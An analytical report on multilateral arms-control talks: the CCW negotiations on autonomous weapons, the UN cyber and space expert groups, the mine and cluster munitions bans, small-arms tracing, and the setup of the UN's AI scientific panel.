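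Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States are all parties to the convention, and all have had to decide whether to use an autonomous function that would help them in an actual war, a decision that would test a norm. None is known to have given up such a function because of the group's texts. Some may have held back for other reasons, such as the risk that a weapon would attack their own side's vehicles.

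### Shared concepts or time to deploy

The best argument for the talks is that governments understand one another far better than they did in 2014. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that framing the debate as a choice between a ban and nothing hides how much states may already agree on. The September transcripts partly support this. Britain, Canada, Israel and the Red Cross want different outcomes, yet all of them accepted that control can mean choices made before an attack as well as supervision during it, and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on its likely effects. Negotiators could write a serious treaty based on these points.

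The group gave governments a common vocabulary, but agreeing on a phrase matters less while they still dispute what it requires of them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the chair asked in 2025 whether human control could be indirect, for instance exercised before a weapon chooses its target. A year later the text allowed indirect control, but not all governments accepted that it limited how indirect the control could be. Türkiye said the phrase added nothing to existing law, Russia wanted to leave the methods to each state, and Bangladesh feared that the safeguards would become optional. The Red Cross insisted that the safeguards were a minimum, while Canada denied that they were existing obligations.

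The opposing claim is that the talks gave states time to deploy the weapons. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, said after the conference that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons enabled atrocities. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, sees military advantage and great-power status as the most important factors.

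The talks bought time only if someone delayed something because of them, though, and armies do not seem to have done so. The governments that build these weapons opposed binding rules throughout, and the war in Ukraine would have pushed both sides towards autonomy whatever diplomats did in Geneva. Talks outside the CCW have not gone better lately. More than 60 countries signed a voluntary text on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 at the next summit signed its successor, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI.

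The states that want a treaty are more likely to have lost time. After the failure of 2021, they could have written one among themselves, as other states had done for landmines. They stayed in the CCW instead, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly encouraged them by calling on the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". They got a text that Russia and the United States accepted, which a treaty among themselves would not have given them. But they spent about two and a half years on a draft that those two governments could cut on the last day, and they have now agreed to two more years under the same rule.

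## Whether membership decided what groups could agree

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without Russia and the United States, but it would leave out some of the armies it most concerns. Diplomats working on cyberspace and space have faced a similar choice between negotiating among a few well-chosen states, which may write specific rules that everyone else ignores, and including all 193 UN members, which may agree only on a text that commits them to very little.

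The table compares what groups with different memberships produced, using the eight cyber and space reports on which groups reached consensus. It shows whether each report's text is specific enough that a state could break it, whether it contains anything new, and whether the states able to do what it discourages accepted it.

| Report | Members | Specific enough to break? | New? | Accepted by the states that matter? |
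|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 2010 | 15 | No, it mainly calls for more dialogue | Little | Yes |
| Cyber, 2013 | 15 | In places, such as the rule against using proxies | Yes, that the UN Charter applies | Yes |
| Cyber, 2015 | 20 | In places, such as the norm on emergency teams | Partly | Yes, and later by every UN member |
| Cyber, March 2021 | All states | Barely | Little | Yes |
| Cyber, May 2021 | 25 | Slightly more than in 2015 | Guidance on the old norms | Yes |
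| Cyber, 2025 | All states | Barely | A permanent forum | Yes, with American reservations |
| Space, 2013 | 15 | In places, such as notice of risky manoeuvres | Little | Yes, but few acted on it |
| Space, 2024 | 24 | No, it lists options | Some ideas for a treaty | The report, but not every proposal in it |

None of the eight gets a clear yes on all three questions. The cyber reports of 2013 and 2015 come closest. In 2013 the experts applied the UN Charter to computers despite earlier doubts from China and Russia, and wrote, as quoted by Just Security, that states "must not use proxies" to commit wrongful acts. Outsiders can more easily check the 2013 space report, but it added little. Vasiliev, who chaired the space group, said the experts had not wanted to "reinvent the wheel".

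### Small groups or open ones

All three of those reports came from groups of 15 or 20, which fits James A. Lewis's argument in his RUSI commentary that "broadening participation works against meaningful agreement" because states with advanced cyber forces will not discuss a basic part of their power with outsiders. Lewis knows the closed groups from the inside, as Tiirmaa-Klaar lists him among the UN support staff who helped get their reports drafted.

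The opposing claim is that a text written by 15 to 25 governments creates no expectation for the others until they have had a say. Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, made this argument when the 2017 cyber group broke up. He said in *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* (2017) that the subject mattered to every member state and belonged in a working group where all could take part in decisions as equals. According to Tikk and Kerttunen, at least 60 governments had competed for the 20 places left in the 2017 group after the five permanent members of the Security Council took theirs.

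The EU's failed code of conduct for space gives this argument some support. EU members agreed on a draft, but according to Secure World Foundation, it failed with other states partly because developing countries and newer space powers were absent from the early discussions. Other governments also disliked the EU's decision to work outside the UN.

Karsten Geier, the German diplomat who chaired the 2017 cyber group, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the group, with 25 members, might be too large for informal exchange and too small to represent the UN's membership (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 19th meeting*, 2017).

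### What divided the cyber experts in 2017

Although Geier's group failed, he reported that its experts had largely agreed on practical matters, such as templates for rating the severity of incidents and procedures for one state to officially notify another. They remained divided over how international law applies and what should follow the group.

On the last day, 23 June, the American and Cuban experts rejected the same draft for opposite reasons. Markoff, the American expert, thought it said too little (*Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, 2017). She had wanted clear statements on self-defence, humanitarian law and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law). She argued that a report without them would be destabilising, because governments would not know what responses to expect.

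Rodríguez objected to the draft's paragraph 34, which he read as legitimising sanctions and even military action by any state that claimed to be the victim of an attack. He also complained that the draft did not call for treaty negotiations.

Each side had a reason to care about wording that a lawyer might find obvious. Schmitt and Vihul argued in Just Security that Cuba's fear was exaggerated, because very few cyber operations would ever amount to an "armed attack", the Charter's condition for self-defence. But they also noted that states such as Cuba lack the technical means to identify an attacker reliably. A right to respond is therefore worth much less to them. The Cipher Brief reported that Russia and China feared the United States would use the disputed language to justify retaliation, and that Chinese officials privately admitted they did not want to settle the law while their own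 capabilities lagged.

Geier kept trying for weeks afterwards, proposing an extra informal meeting and terms for a compromise. The great majority of the experts said they could work with the terms, but a few refused. Tikk and Kerttunen doubt that any single point decided the outcome.

A smaller group would probably have had the same quarrel, because the United States, Russia and China would all have been in it. The first cyber group had only 15 members and also failed. Its Russian chair said that the members, even with interpreters, "spoke different languages with respect to essential issues". Lewis attributes the failure to American opposition, and Tiirmaa-Klaar to disagreement among the permanent members and a general lack of interest.

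### Two agreements in 2021

Seventeen of the 25 states in the 2017 group also sat in the group that succeeded in May 2021, according to lists from the United Nations and Meyer. Cuba was among the eight that left, but its absence may not explain the later success, because the open group had reached consensus two months earlier with Cuba taking part. Cuba had welcomed the open group at that group's first meeting, according to Cuba's *73 UNGA* (2019).

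Insiders give several reasons for the change. The American resolution that created the new closed group moved national views on international law into a separate annex, which eased much of the pressure on the report, though the annex was still among the last points in dispute. Tiirmaa-Klaar says every side gained something. Western governments got passages on law and on identifying attackers, China got text on supply chains, Russia got a sentence about the next open group, and developing countries got more on consultation and help with their defences. The United States and Russia also had a presidential summit coming in June, and they announced its date two days before the experts finished.

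Johanna Weaver, Australia's expert, thought openness had helped. She told Tiirmaa-Klaar that countries outside the main blocs had said repeatedly and publicly in the open group that ending without a result was not an option. By then the group had a good draft, and no great power wanted to be blamed for blocking it. This is a real objection to Lewis's view, since a wide membership can make a veto politically harder. But the text that this pressure helped to pass had already dropped the hardest question.

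The dispute over whether humanitarian law applies to cyber operations was a fairer test of whether membership mattered. The open and closed groups met over the same two years under similar mandates, and the same powers took part in both. Meyer recalls that observers hoped the smaller group, talking in private, would clarify what the open one could not. The closed group kept the subject in its agreed report, which the open group had not done, but only called for further study. Its report also explains the eleven norms in more detail. The smaller group thus improved the drafting but did not resolve the main dispute.

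The open group contributed by getting the other states to accept the closed groups' work. At its first session in September 2019, diplomats new to the subject said they would build on the earlier reports. Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls that they did not want to look like Russia's puppets. The two claims about membership are compatible here, because 20 governments wrote the norms and the rest later adopted them.

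### What divided the space group in 2023

The open group on space threats ended much worse. Its chair, the Chilean diplomat Hellmut Lagos Koller, opened the final session in August 2023 by saying he could "smell consensus in the air". China's delegation replied that it sensed the "smell of tension", according to Project Ploughshares.

The dispute was over "responsible behaviour", the idea on which the Assembly had founded the group. The idea appeals to Western governments because many satellites can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, so it is easier to judge what a satellite does than to define which satellites are weapons. China called the division between responsible and irresponsible conduct a political tool. Venezuela feared that such vague terms could make fighting in space look acceptable, a concern similar to Cuba's about cyberspace in 2017. India considered the terms subjective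 but offered its own wording. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Nicaragua insisted that only legally binding rules would be enough.

Supporters of the process also disagreed. Switzerland and Sweden wanted the report to make recommendations, while the United States warned against ambitious but rushed ones and Israel thought many of the recommendations were premature. The American delegation was eventually willing to let the report mention a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, an idea it had long opposed.

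After the first day, the delegates negotiated without cameras or non-governmental observers. Three days later, Lagos gave up on a substantive report and offered a purely procedural one. Russia and China said the change had surprised them, though Britain and Australia said Lagos had announced it the day before. Russia and China rejected the procedural report, as did Syria, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Lagos later told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the blocking states would not accept any mention of norms of responsible behaviour, even though the Assembly had asked the group to recommend such norms.

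Accounts differ on how many states were responsible. According to the UN General Assembly's record, France told the same committee that one state had blocked the report. Arms Control Association's *Using Multilateralism to Fill the Space Policy Vacuum* blames a handful of states, and Project Ploughshares names nine that resisted the group's approach. Breaking Defense's *Russia spikes UN effort on norms to reduce space threats* (2023) presents Russia as the main opponent. The head of the Russian delegation said the group had ignored Moscow's views, although the draft referred to the treaty that Russia and China had proposed.

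If Russia was the decisive objector, opening the group to all states did not cause the failure, because Russia has also had a seat in the closed groups. The wider membership gave Russia allies, but it also gave the other side a coalition too large to fit in any closed group. Thirty-nine states, including Germany, Japan, Malawi and Samoa, signed a closing statement supporting the work.

Participation was still unequal when membership was open. According to the UNIDIR study *OEWG on Reducing Space Threats* (Azcárate Ortega and Erickson, 2024), 78 states attended, but Western states made about 44 percent of all spoken contributions and African states under 4 percent. A small country may attend an open group and still have little influence on the text.

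Breaking Defense called the prospects for the next closed group dim, but the group reached consensus in 2024. It had 24 members, one fewer than the group that failed on the same subject in 2019, and a difference that small cannot explain the result. The 2024 group was also working on a treaty, the approach Russia and China prefer, and its members did not have to endorse each proposal in their report.

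### Diplomats, engineers and chairs

Who the experts are might matter more than how many there are. Early cyber groups mixed diplomats with technical specialists, military officers and a few academics. Even in 2017, according to the United Nations list, Serbia sent a lieutenant colonel from its army's telecommunications department and Senegal sent a director from its ministry of posts and telecommunications. By 2019 nearly all the experts were senior diplomats or officials with cyber policy jobs.

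Tiirmaa-Klaar thinks this improved the talks, because by then foreign ministries had diplomats who knew the subject. The results do not clearly support her view. The mixed groups agreed on reports in 2013 and 2015 but failed to in 2017, and the specialist diplomats of 2021 mostly explained what earlier groups had written. More engineers would not have helped in 2017 either, because the experts could already agree on the technical questions.

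Engineers did better with space debris, where space agencies wrote guidelines that many operators follow. But rivals share an interest in keeping orbits clear, and following the guidelines does not mean giving up a weapon. Once a technical problem involves weapons, governments can argue over which body should handle it. In 2023 China said that missile tests against satellites were not a major source of debris, and that the UN committee on peaceful uses of space should deal with them. That committee does not discuss military activities. Governments named every expert in the cyber and space groups, so none of these groups has tried using independent scientists.

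Insiders give chairs much of the credit. Tiirmaa-Klaar praises Deborah Stokes of Australia for building consensus in 2013 and Carlos Perez of Brazil for his private diplomacy between experts in 2015. She also says Geier knew the subject well and did everything he could, but he still failed. The most telling case is Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, because his space group failed in 2019, his cyber group succeeded in 2021, and his skills can hardly have changed so much in two years. A good chair can find an agreement that the main powers are willing to accept, and a bad one could presumably miss it, but the record contains no case of a chair persuading a major power that had decided to refuse.

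Long acquaintance between negotiators may also have helped. Michele Markoff and her Russian counterpart, Andrey Krutskikh, had worked together on disarmament since the Cold War and belonged to the cyber groups from the start. Tiirmaa-Klaar finds it hard to imagine the groups without them.

### Companies and campaigners

Governments have mostly kept companies and civil society at a distance. According to Lewis, the host of a 2013 dinner organised by a large American technology company invited the cyber negotiators there to speak, and none did. Lewis thinks governments would speak more today but would be just as opposed to sharing decisions. He says China and Russia will not negotiate seriously with outsiders present.

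The 2023 space talks cast some doubt on whether excluding outsiders helps. Non-governmental participants made only 3.4 percent of the spoken contributions, and delegates sent them out for most of the last session, but the private talks still failed. When Russia wanted to discuss even the procedural report behind closed doors, the Philippines called it excessive to keep others from watching states decide "something really simple".

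Azcárate Ortega and Erickson found that companies, academics and campaigners outside the UN groups shared many of the states' worries, including deliberate debris and cyber interference with satellites. These outsiders also proposed looking at ways to deal with violations of voluntary commitments, and better scientific monitoring of how satellites behave. Sceptics of the UN groups complain that both are lacking. Commercial firms make up about 80 percent of the space economy. Admitting them would not have changed Russia's mind, but it might have produced measures that operators could use.

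Access to the Global Mechanism is still in dispute, and Russia and Iran want states to decide by consensus how to involve outsiders, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026).

### How much twelve groups can show

Of the twelve cyber and space groups that have finished their work, eight reached consensus on a substantive report. Closed and open groups succeeded at the same rate, six out of nine and two out of three. Size looks more important among the closed groups, where four of the five with 15 or 20 members succeeded but only two of the four with 24 or 25 did.

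That difference could easily be due to chance. If the eight successes had been spread at random among the twelve groups, the five smallest groups would have had at least four of them about 42 percent of the time. The calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the groups as independent when the same powers, and often the same diplomats, sat in one after another.

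The order of events also makes it hard to tell how much membership mattered. The small groups came first, when states had easier questions to settle, such as whether the Charter applies at all. Groups grew as more governments took an interest, and by then the remaining questions were the ones earlier experts had avoided. Relations between the major powers worsened over the same years. Christopher Painter, the first American cyber envoy, cautions that tension alone does not predict the results. In remarks that Tiirmaa-Klaar quotes, he points out that the United States and Russia agreed in 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, and again in 2021, because both saw some value in a text.

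Twelve cases are enough to reject the simplest versions of both claims, since open groups have reached agreement and closed ones have failed to. The cases cannot show whether 15 governments would have written a more precise report than 25 did in 2021, or whether the 2015 norms would have spread as widely if the other states had never had a working group.

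## Whether mandates and decision rules decided the results

Governments argue over the verb in a group's mandate long before the group meets. In 2018, according to a United Nations summary of the votes, the United States wanted a closed cyber group to "continue to study" cooperative measures, while Russia wanted an open one to "further develop" the norms. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, but neither added a norm.

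The table below sorts the groups by the task that states gave them. It adds some older groups on mines, munitions and small arms.

| Task | Group | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Study or discuss | Six closed cyber groups, 2004–2021 | Four reports, including the eleven norms |
| Study or discuss | Space, 2012–2013 | A list of confidence-building measures |
| Study or discuss | Explosive remnants of war (CCW), 2002 | Advice to negotiate |
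| Study or discuss | Anti-vehicle mines (CCW), 2002–2006 | No rules |
| Study or discuss | Tracing of small arms, 2002–2003 | Advice to negotiate |
| Develop norms | Two open cyber groups, 2019–2025 | Reports with no new norms |
| Develop norms | Space, 2022–2023 | Nothing |
| Propose elements | Space, 2018–2019 | Nothing |
| Propose elements | Space, 2023–2024 | A list of options |
| Propose elements | Autonomous weapons, 2024–2026 | A set of elements |
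| Negotiate | Explosive remnants of war (CCW), 2003 | A binding protocol |
| Negotiate | Tracing of small arms, 2004–2005 | A non-binding instrument |
| Negotiate | Cluster munitions (CCW), 2008–2011 | Nothing |

Some groups succeeded and others failed with every kind of task. The eleven cyber norms came from a group that the Assembly had asked to study the subject, while the three groups it asked to develop norms added none. Mandates seem to limit what a group can produce, because no group in the table produced a finished instrument unless states had told it to negotiate one.

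### The space group that was asked for a treaty

The General Assembly asked the 2018–2019 space group for elements of a binding treaty, in a resolution that Russia and China sponsored and the United States voted against. Russia, China and UNODA held a preparatory workshop in Beijing the month before the first session, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on further practical measures* (2019). Patriota, the chair, wrote that Russia and China's draft treaty against placing weapons in space was a "recurring point of reference" in the debate.

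None of the experts disputed that the UN Charter applies in space, and they generally accepted that a state must consult others before doing anything that might interfere with their satellites. Some were wary of discussing humanitarian law, because that might suggest that war in space was acceptable. Cuba had made much the same objection in the cyber group two years earlier.

The official report says only that the group reached no consensus. According to Reitmann, the United States did not join the consensus because it thought the text too closely resembled a treaty. Washington has long worried that a ban on space weapons would restrict its missile defences. Critics of the Russian and Chinese draft also say that it has no system for checking compliance and does not address jamming, deliberate debris or close approaches to other countries' satellites.

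The treaty mandate made this quarrel unavoidable, but it was probably not its underlying cause. Reitmann says that similar concerns kept the United States from signing the EU's code of conduct, which was voluntary.

Two other groups help to isolate the effect of the mandate. In 2018 the Conference on Disarmament set up a subsidiary body on the same subject, with the looser task of finding common ground and considering effective measures. It met seven times and adopted a report by consensus, according to Daniel Porras of UNIDIR, who was a consultant to Patriota's group. The report could describe a treaty and voluntary measures as complementary without anyone having to accept the contents of either.

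The copy of the 2023–2024 space group's report published by WFUNA shows that the group had the same treaty mandate as the earlier group that failed, yet it reached consensus on a collection of ideas. The mandate therefore didn't make the first group's failure inevitable, though it did push the experts towards the kind of text that one of them was sure to refuse.

### What the weapons convention has produced

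The closest comparison for the autonomous weapons talks is the earlier history of the CCW, the convention that hosts them. Contrary to a common claim, the CCW continued to produce rules after it banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996, extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, points out that they have added no protocol since.

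The laser protocol also grew out of expert work. From 1989 to 1991, the Red Cross gathered doctors, lawyers and military specialists to study blinding weapons, and a group of governmental experts prepared the conference that adopted the protocol. The United States opposed a ban until shortly before the conference. In October 1995, the month the conference adopted the protocol, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that campaigners said could blind soldiers.

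A government that gives up a weapon it was about to buy comes close to the kind of restraint that is rare in the cyber and space records. But governments gave up little in this case, because armies did not yet depend on blinding lasers, and the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily or that blind someone by accident while aimed at equipment.

The 2003 protocol deals with shells, bombs and grenades that remain dangerous after a war because they failed to explode or because soldiers abandoned them. Maresca, in *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*, a history by a Red Cross lawyer, traces it to a study of Kosovo. The study found that munitions other than antipersonnel mines had caused more than two-thirds of the civilian casualties there. In 2000 the Red Cross proposed four rules:

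- those who use munitions should clear what is left, or help others to clear it;
- they should give technical information to clearance teams;
- they should warn civilians;
- nobody should use cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, against military targets in populated places.

The convention's parties set up an expert group in December 2001 to "discuss ways and means" of dealing with the problem and to recommend whether to negotiate. The group met for five weeks in 2002, and support grew for the first three rules. On cluster munitions, China, Russia and Pakistan worried about the cost of altering or destroying their stocks, and Russia and the United States thought existing law was adequate if armies followed it.

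The parties then divided the subject according to how far they agreed. Under the mandate reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Work on Explosive Remnants of War* (2006), the group was to "negotiate an instrument" on measures after a conflict, explore whether voluntary practices could make munitions more reliable, and only "further study" the design of particular weapons, including cluster munitions.

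The results matched the wording of the group's mandate. The post-conflict measures became binding rules in November 2003, and the reliability practices became voluntary guidance. The study of weapon design continued for three more years. Other experts found a British method for ranking the danger of munitions too subjective, and the group's table of munition types was still unfinished in 2006.

The rules that passed were weaker than the Red Cross had asked for. According to UNODA's *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War*, the protocol gives responsibility to whoever controls the territory. A state that fired the munitions but no longer controls the territory has to help only "where feasible".

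The United States spent most of the negotiations asking for a political text instead of a treaty. It had backed the 2002 mandate partly because, according to the United Nations record, the mandate "did not prejudge the outcome", including whether the result would be binding. Nearly every other party wanted a protocol. At the final session, after amendments to important articles, the American delegation accepted one, and the United States joined the protocol in 2009.

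The roles were reversed on anti-vehicle mines. In 2000 the United States proposed that all such mines be detectable, and that those scattered from a distance destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. Many governments thought these mines were a different problem from dud shells, since a mine is meant to stay live until something sets it off whereas a dud has malfunctioned, so the parties discussed them separately. Those discussions never reached the negotiating stage. Russia, China and Pakistan were among those that resisted, and when the talks failed in 2006, the United States and about two dozen others announced national policies instead.

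The cluster munitions talks had the strongest mandate and still failed. In late 2007 the parties told the group to negotiate, and it produced a draft protocol that banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many newer ones for up to twelve years. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel supported the draft or could have accepted it. In November 2011 about fifty governments, with Norway, Austria and Mexico prominent among them, rejected it. Most of them had already banned the weapons among themselves and feared that a weaker treaty would make cluster munitions acceptable again.

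Here the supporters of a stricter rule used the veto, which fits poorly with the view that consensus is a tool of the great powers. They may have been wrong to do so. The United States said the ban on old munitions would have covered about two million of its own, more than all the parties to the stricter treaty together have destroyed. But much of that stock was ageing, and the United States might have scrapped it anyway.

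### Ottawa and Oslo

Campaigners blame the consensus rule for most of the convention's failures. Reaching Critical Will complained in its *CCW Report* on the parties' 2019 meeting that a "handful of states" had again obstructed almost every item, so the agreed outcomes reflected the lowest common denominator. The alternative is to negotiate elsewhere under rules that allow a vote.

Governments have twice gone outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to negotiate a ban. The convention's 1996 rules banned antipersonnel mines that detectors cannot find but let armies keep using the rest within limits, so Canada invited willing states to write a full ban. They finished it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and signed it in Ottawa that December. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left the talks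 when it didn't get them. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions after the convention's 2006 conference refused to negotiate on them, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, which opened for signature in Oslo.

| Treaty | Could a vote decide? | What parties must do | United States, Russia, China and India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Not use or transfer the weapon | All joined |
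| Explosive remnants, 2003 | No | Clear, record and warn | All joined |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Not use, make, keep or transfer them, and destroy stocks in four years | None joined |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | The same, with eight years to destroy stocks | None joined |

The treaties written outside the CCW demand much more, and they have changed states' conduct. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by the campaign that promoted the mine ban, 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. More than fifty countries once made these mines, and only about a dozen still reserve the right to do so. The parties to the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks of some 1.5 million weapons in 2023.

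The mine ban also has a monitoring body, which the cyber norms lack. Its campaigners have tracked every government's conduct since the late 1990s, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the project the "de facto monitoring regime" for the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The project has no inspectors and relies on public information and a network of researchers.

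Many of the states that destroyed mines may no longer have wanted them, a common problem in judging the effect of commitments that states choose for themselves. Finland is harder to explain that way. It shares a long border with Russia and its army valued mines, so it stayed out of the treaty until 2012. It then destroyed a million mines by 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records that Poland, which also ratified in 2012, had destroyed more than a million by 2016.

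Both countries have now left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were to follow early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries cited the threat from Russia. Finland planned to start training conscripts in the use of mines in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to make millions of mines.

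The withdrawals are bad news for the ban, but they are also some of the best evidence that it worked. Governments that now want millions of mines had destroyed their stockpiles and gone without for a decade. They probably would not have done so without the treaty, though the threat from Russia looked smaller in 2012 and Finland had money to spend on other weapons. They also left openly, under the treaty's procedure, before they started making mines again. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in.

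The Mine Ban Treaty's force was limited when a party was fighting for survival. A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

The big military powers that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty have behaved unevenly. Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army uses them at home. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are probably still producing them. The United States had hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991 and had exported none for 32 years when it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Its export moratorium began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it, but the stigma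 that campaigners built may have made it harder to drop. China said about a decade ago that it held fewer than five million mines, against earlier outside estimates of 110 million, but nobody can check either number.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions fits the same pattern. No party is known to have used the weapons since joining. Russia and Ukraine, which are not parties, have both used them since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania left this treaty too, in March 2025.

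Casualty figures are a poor guide to whether mandates and decision rules decided the results. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine clearance charity MAG, puts deaths and injuries from mines and unexploded munitions at 6,929 in 2025, up 10 percent in a year. Myanmar, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, had the most. The sharp rise in Syria came largely from people going home to land that was already dangerous, according to *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. The treaty still has 162 parties because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently.

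Leaving the consensus forum led to real disarmament by middling military powers and much less by the strongest ones. Whether that result is worthwhile depends on the weapon. Dozens of ordinary armies had mines, and each one that gave them up made some place safer. A ban on destructive satellite tests would achieve little without Russia, China and India, since hardly anyone else can carry them out. Autonomous weapons may be closer to mines, because many armies can afford cheap drones. In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

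The best argument for consensus is that the strongest powers stay involved. All four in the table accepted the 2003 protocol, and Ukraine is also a party, so both sides of the war in Ukraine will have duties of clearance and warning when the fighting stops. That will be the protocol's first large test. Until then, its wide membership mostly shows that the powers will join a treaty that lets them keep their weapons. Some governments also object on principle to moving talks outside the CCW. Brazil told the General Assembly in 2019 that it had supported the CCW's talks on cluster munitions but had taken no part in the Oslo process, according to a UN record.

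### Tracing small arms

Police can sometimes find out who diverted a seized rifle to the black market if it has a serial number and someone kept a record of its sale. In 2001 the General Assembly asked for a group of governmental experts to study whether an international instrument on tracing such weapons was feasible. The group reported in 2003 that it was feasible and desirable. An open working group then negotiated the text, and the Assembly adopted it in December 2005.

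This is the clearest case outside the CCW of an expert study leading to agreed rules. The experts had a narrow question with a technical answer, and no government had to give up a weapon. Many diplomats wanted a binding treaty that also covered ammunition, but the United States and some others would accept neither, so the instrument became a political commitment covering only weapons.

It asks governments to ensure that manufacturers mark every weapon, to mark imported weapons where possible, to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and most other records for 20, to answer one another's tracing requests, and to report every two years. Compliance is patchy. It is also hard to measure, because governments describe their own performance and roughly half of UN members send no report in a typical round. Those that do report usually say they require marking at the factory, which most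 large manufacturers already did for their own reasons. Marking at import and keeping records are more demanding, and poorer countries in particular often lack the machines and databases.

Since 2015 the UN's development goals have included an indicator for the share of seized weapons whose origin the authorities have traced, but few countries supply usable figures. The instrument gave police a common procedure and a contact to write to, much as the cyber directory did for incident responders, but nobody can say how many more guns they trace because of it.

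### Whether mandates are causes or effects

A sceptic would say that states grant a strong mandate when they already agree, so the 2002 mandate to negotiate did not cause the 2003 protocol. The parties' 2002 decision supports this. In that single decision, they told the group to negotiate what they mostly agreed on and to study what they didn't.

The CCW's record alone can't show whether strong mandates decided the results, because its parties grant mandates by consensus, so strong mandates tend to coincide with agreement. The General Assembly is a better test because it can create groups by majority vote. It outvoted objectors to create the two space groups on treaty elements and the 2022–2023 group on norms. One produced a list of options and the others produced nothing. Similarly, the CCW's parties granted the 2007 cluster munitions mandate while many of them were writing a different treaty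 elsewhere. In these cases, strong mandates without much underlying agreement achieved very little.

Four cases are a small sample, but the sceptic's account omits how a mandate to negotiate can change a state's position. In 2002 the United States had agreed only to negotiate, not to accept a treaty, and a year of drafting among states that nearly all wanted a protocol changed its position. A mandate only to continue discussions would have given the American delegation no text to amend and no final session at which to give way. The group on weapon design, which kept its mandate to study, was in that position.

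The 2002 mandate also left open whether the result would be binding, as the November 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons does, which gives supporters of a treaty some reason for comfort. But the 2002 mandate included the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in 2026, and it dealt with cleaning up after a war, whereas Russia is now being asked to limit weapons it is using in a war.

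## How the UN's AI expert bodies are set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) and split the work of a single cyber or space GGE between them. A panel of scientists assesses the evidence, and governments meet once a year to discuss how to respond. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (79/325, 2025), limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote.

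### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their task is to synthesise and analyse existing studies of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, not to do their own research. They must publish one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects when they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe the evidence that a safeguard works but should not tell governments to adopt it. The panel cannot set rules or enforce standards, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

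Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did so in five weeks in autumn 2025. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 of them. Governments could nominate people, but he only had to give those nominations "due consideration". He also had to balance regions and genders, and could pick no UN staff and no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. The 19 women and 21 men he chose come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

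The Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The US delegate called the panel and the annual meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the broadcaster WTOP (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

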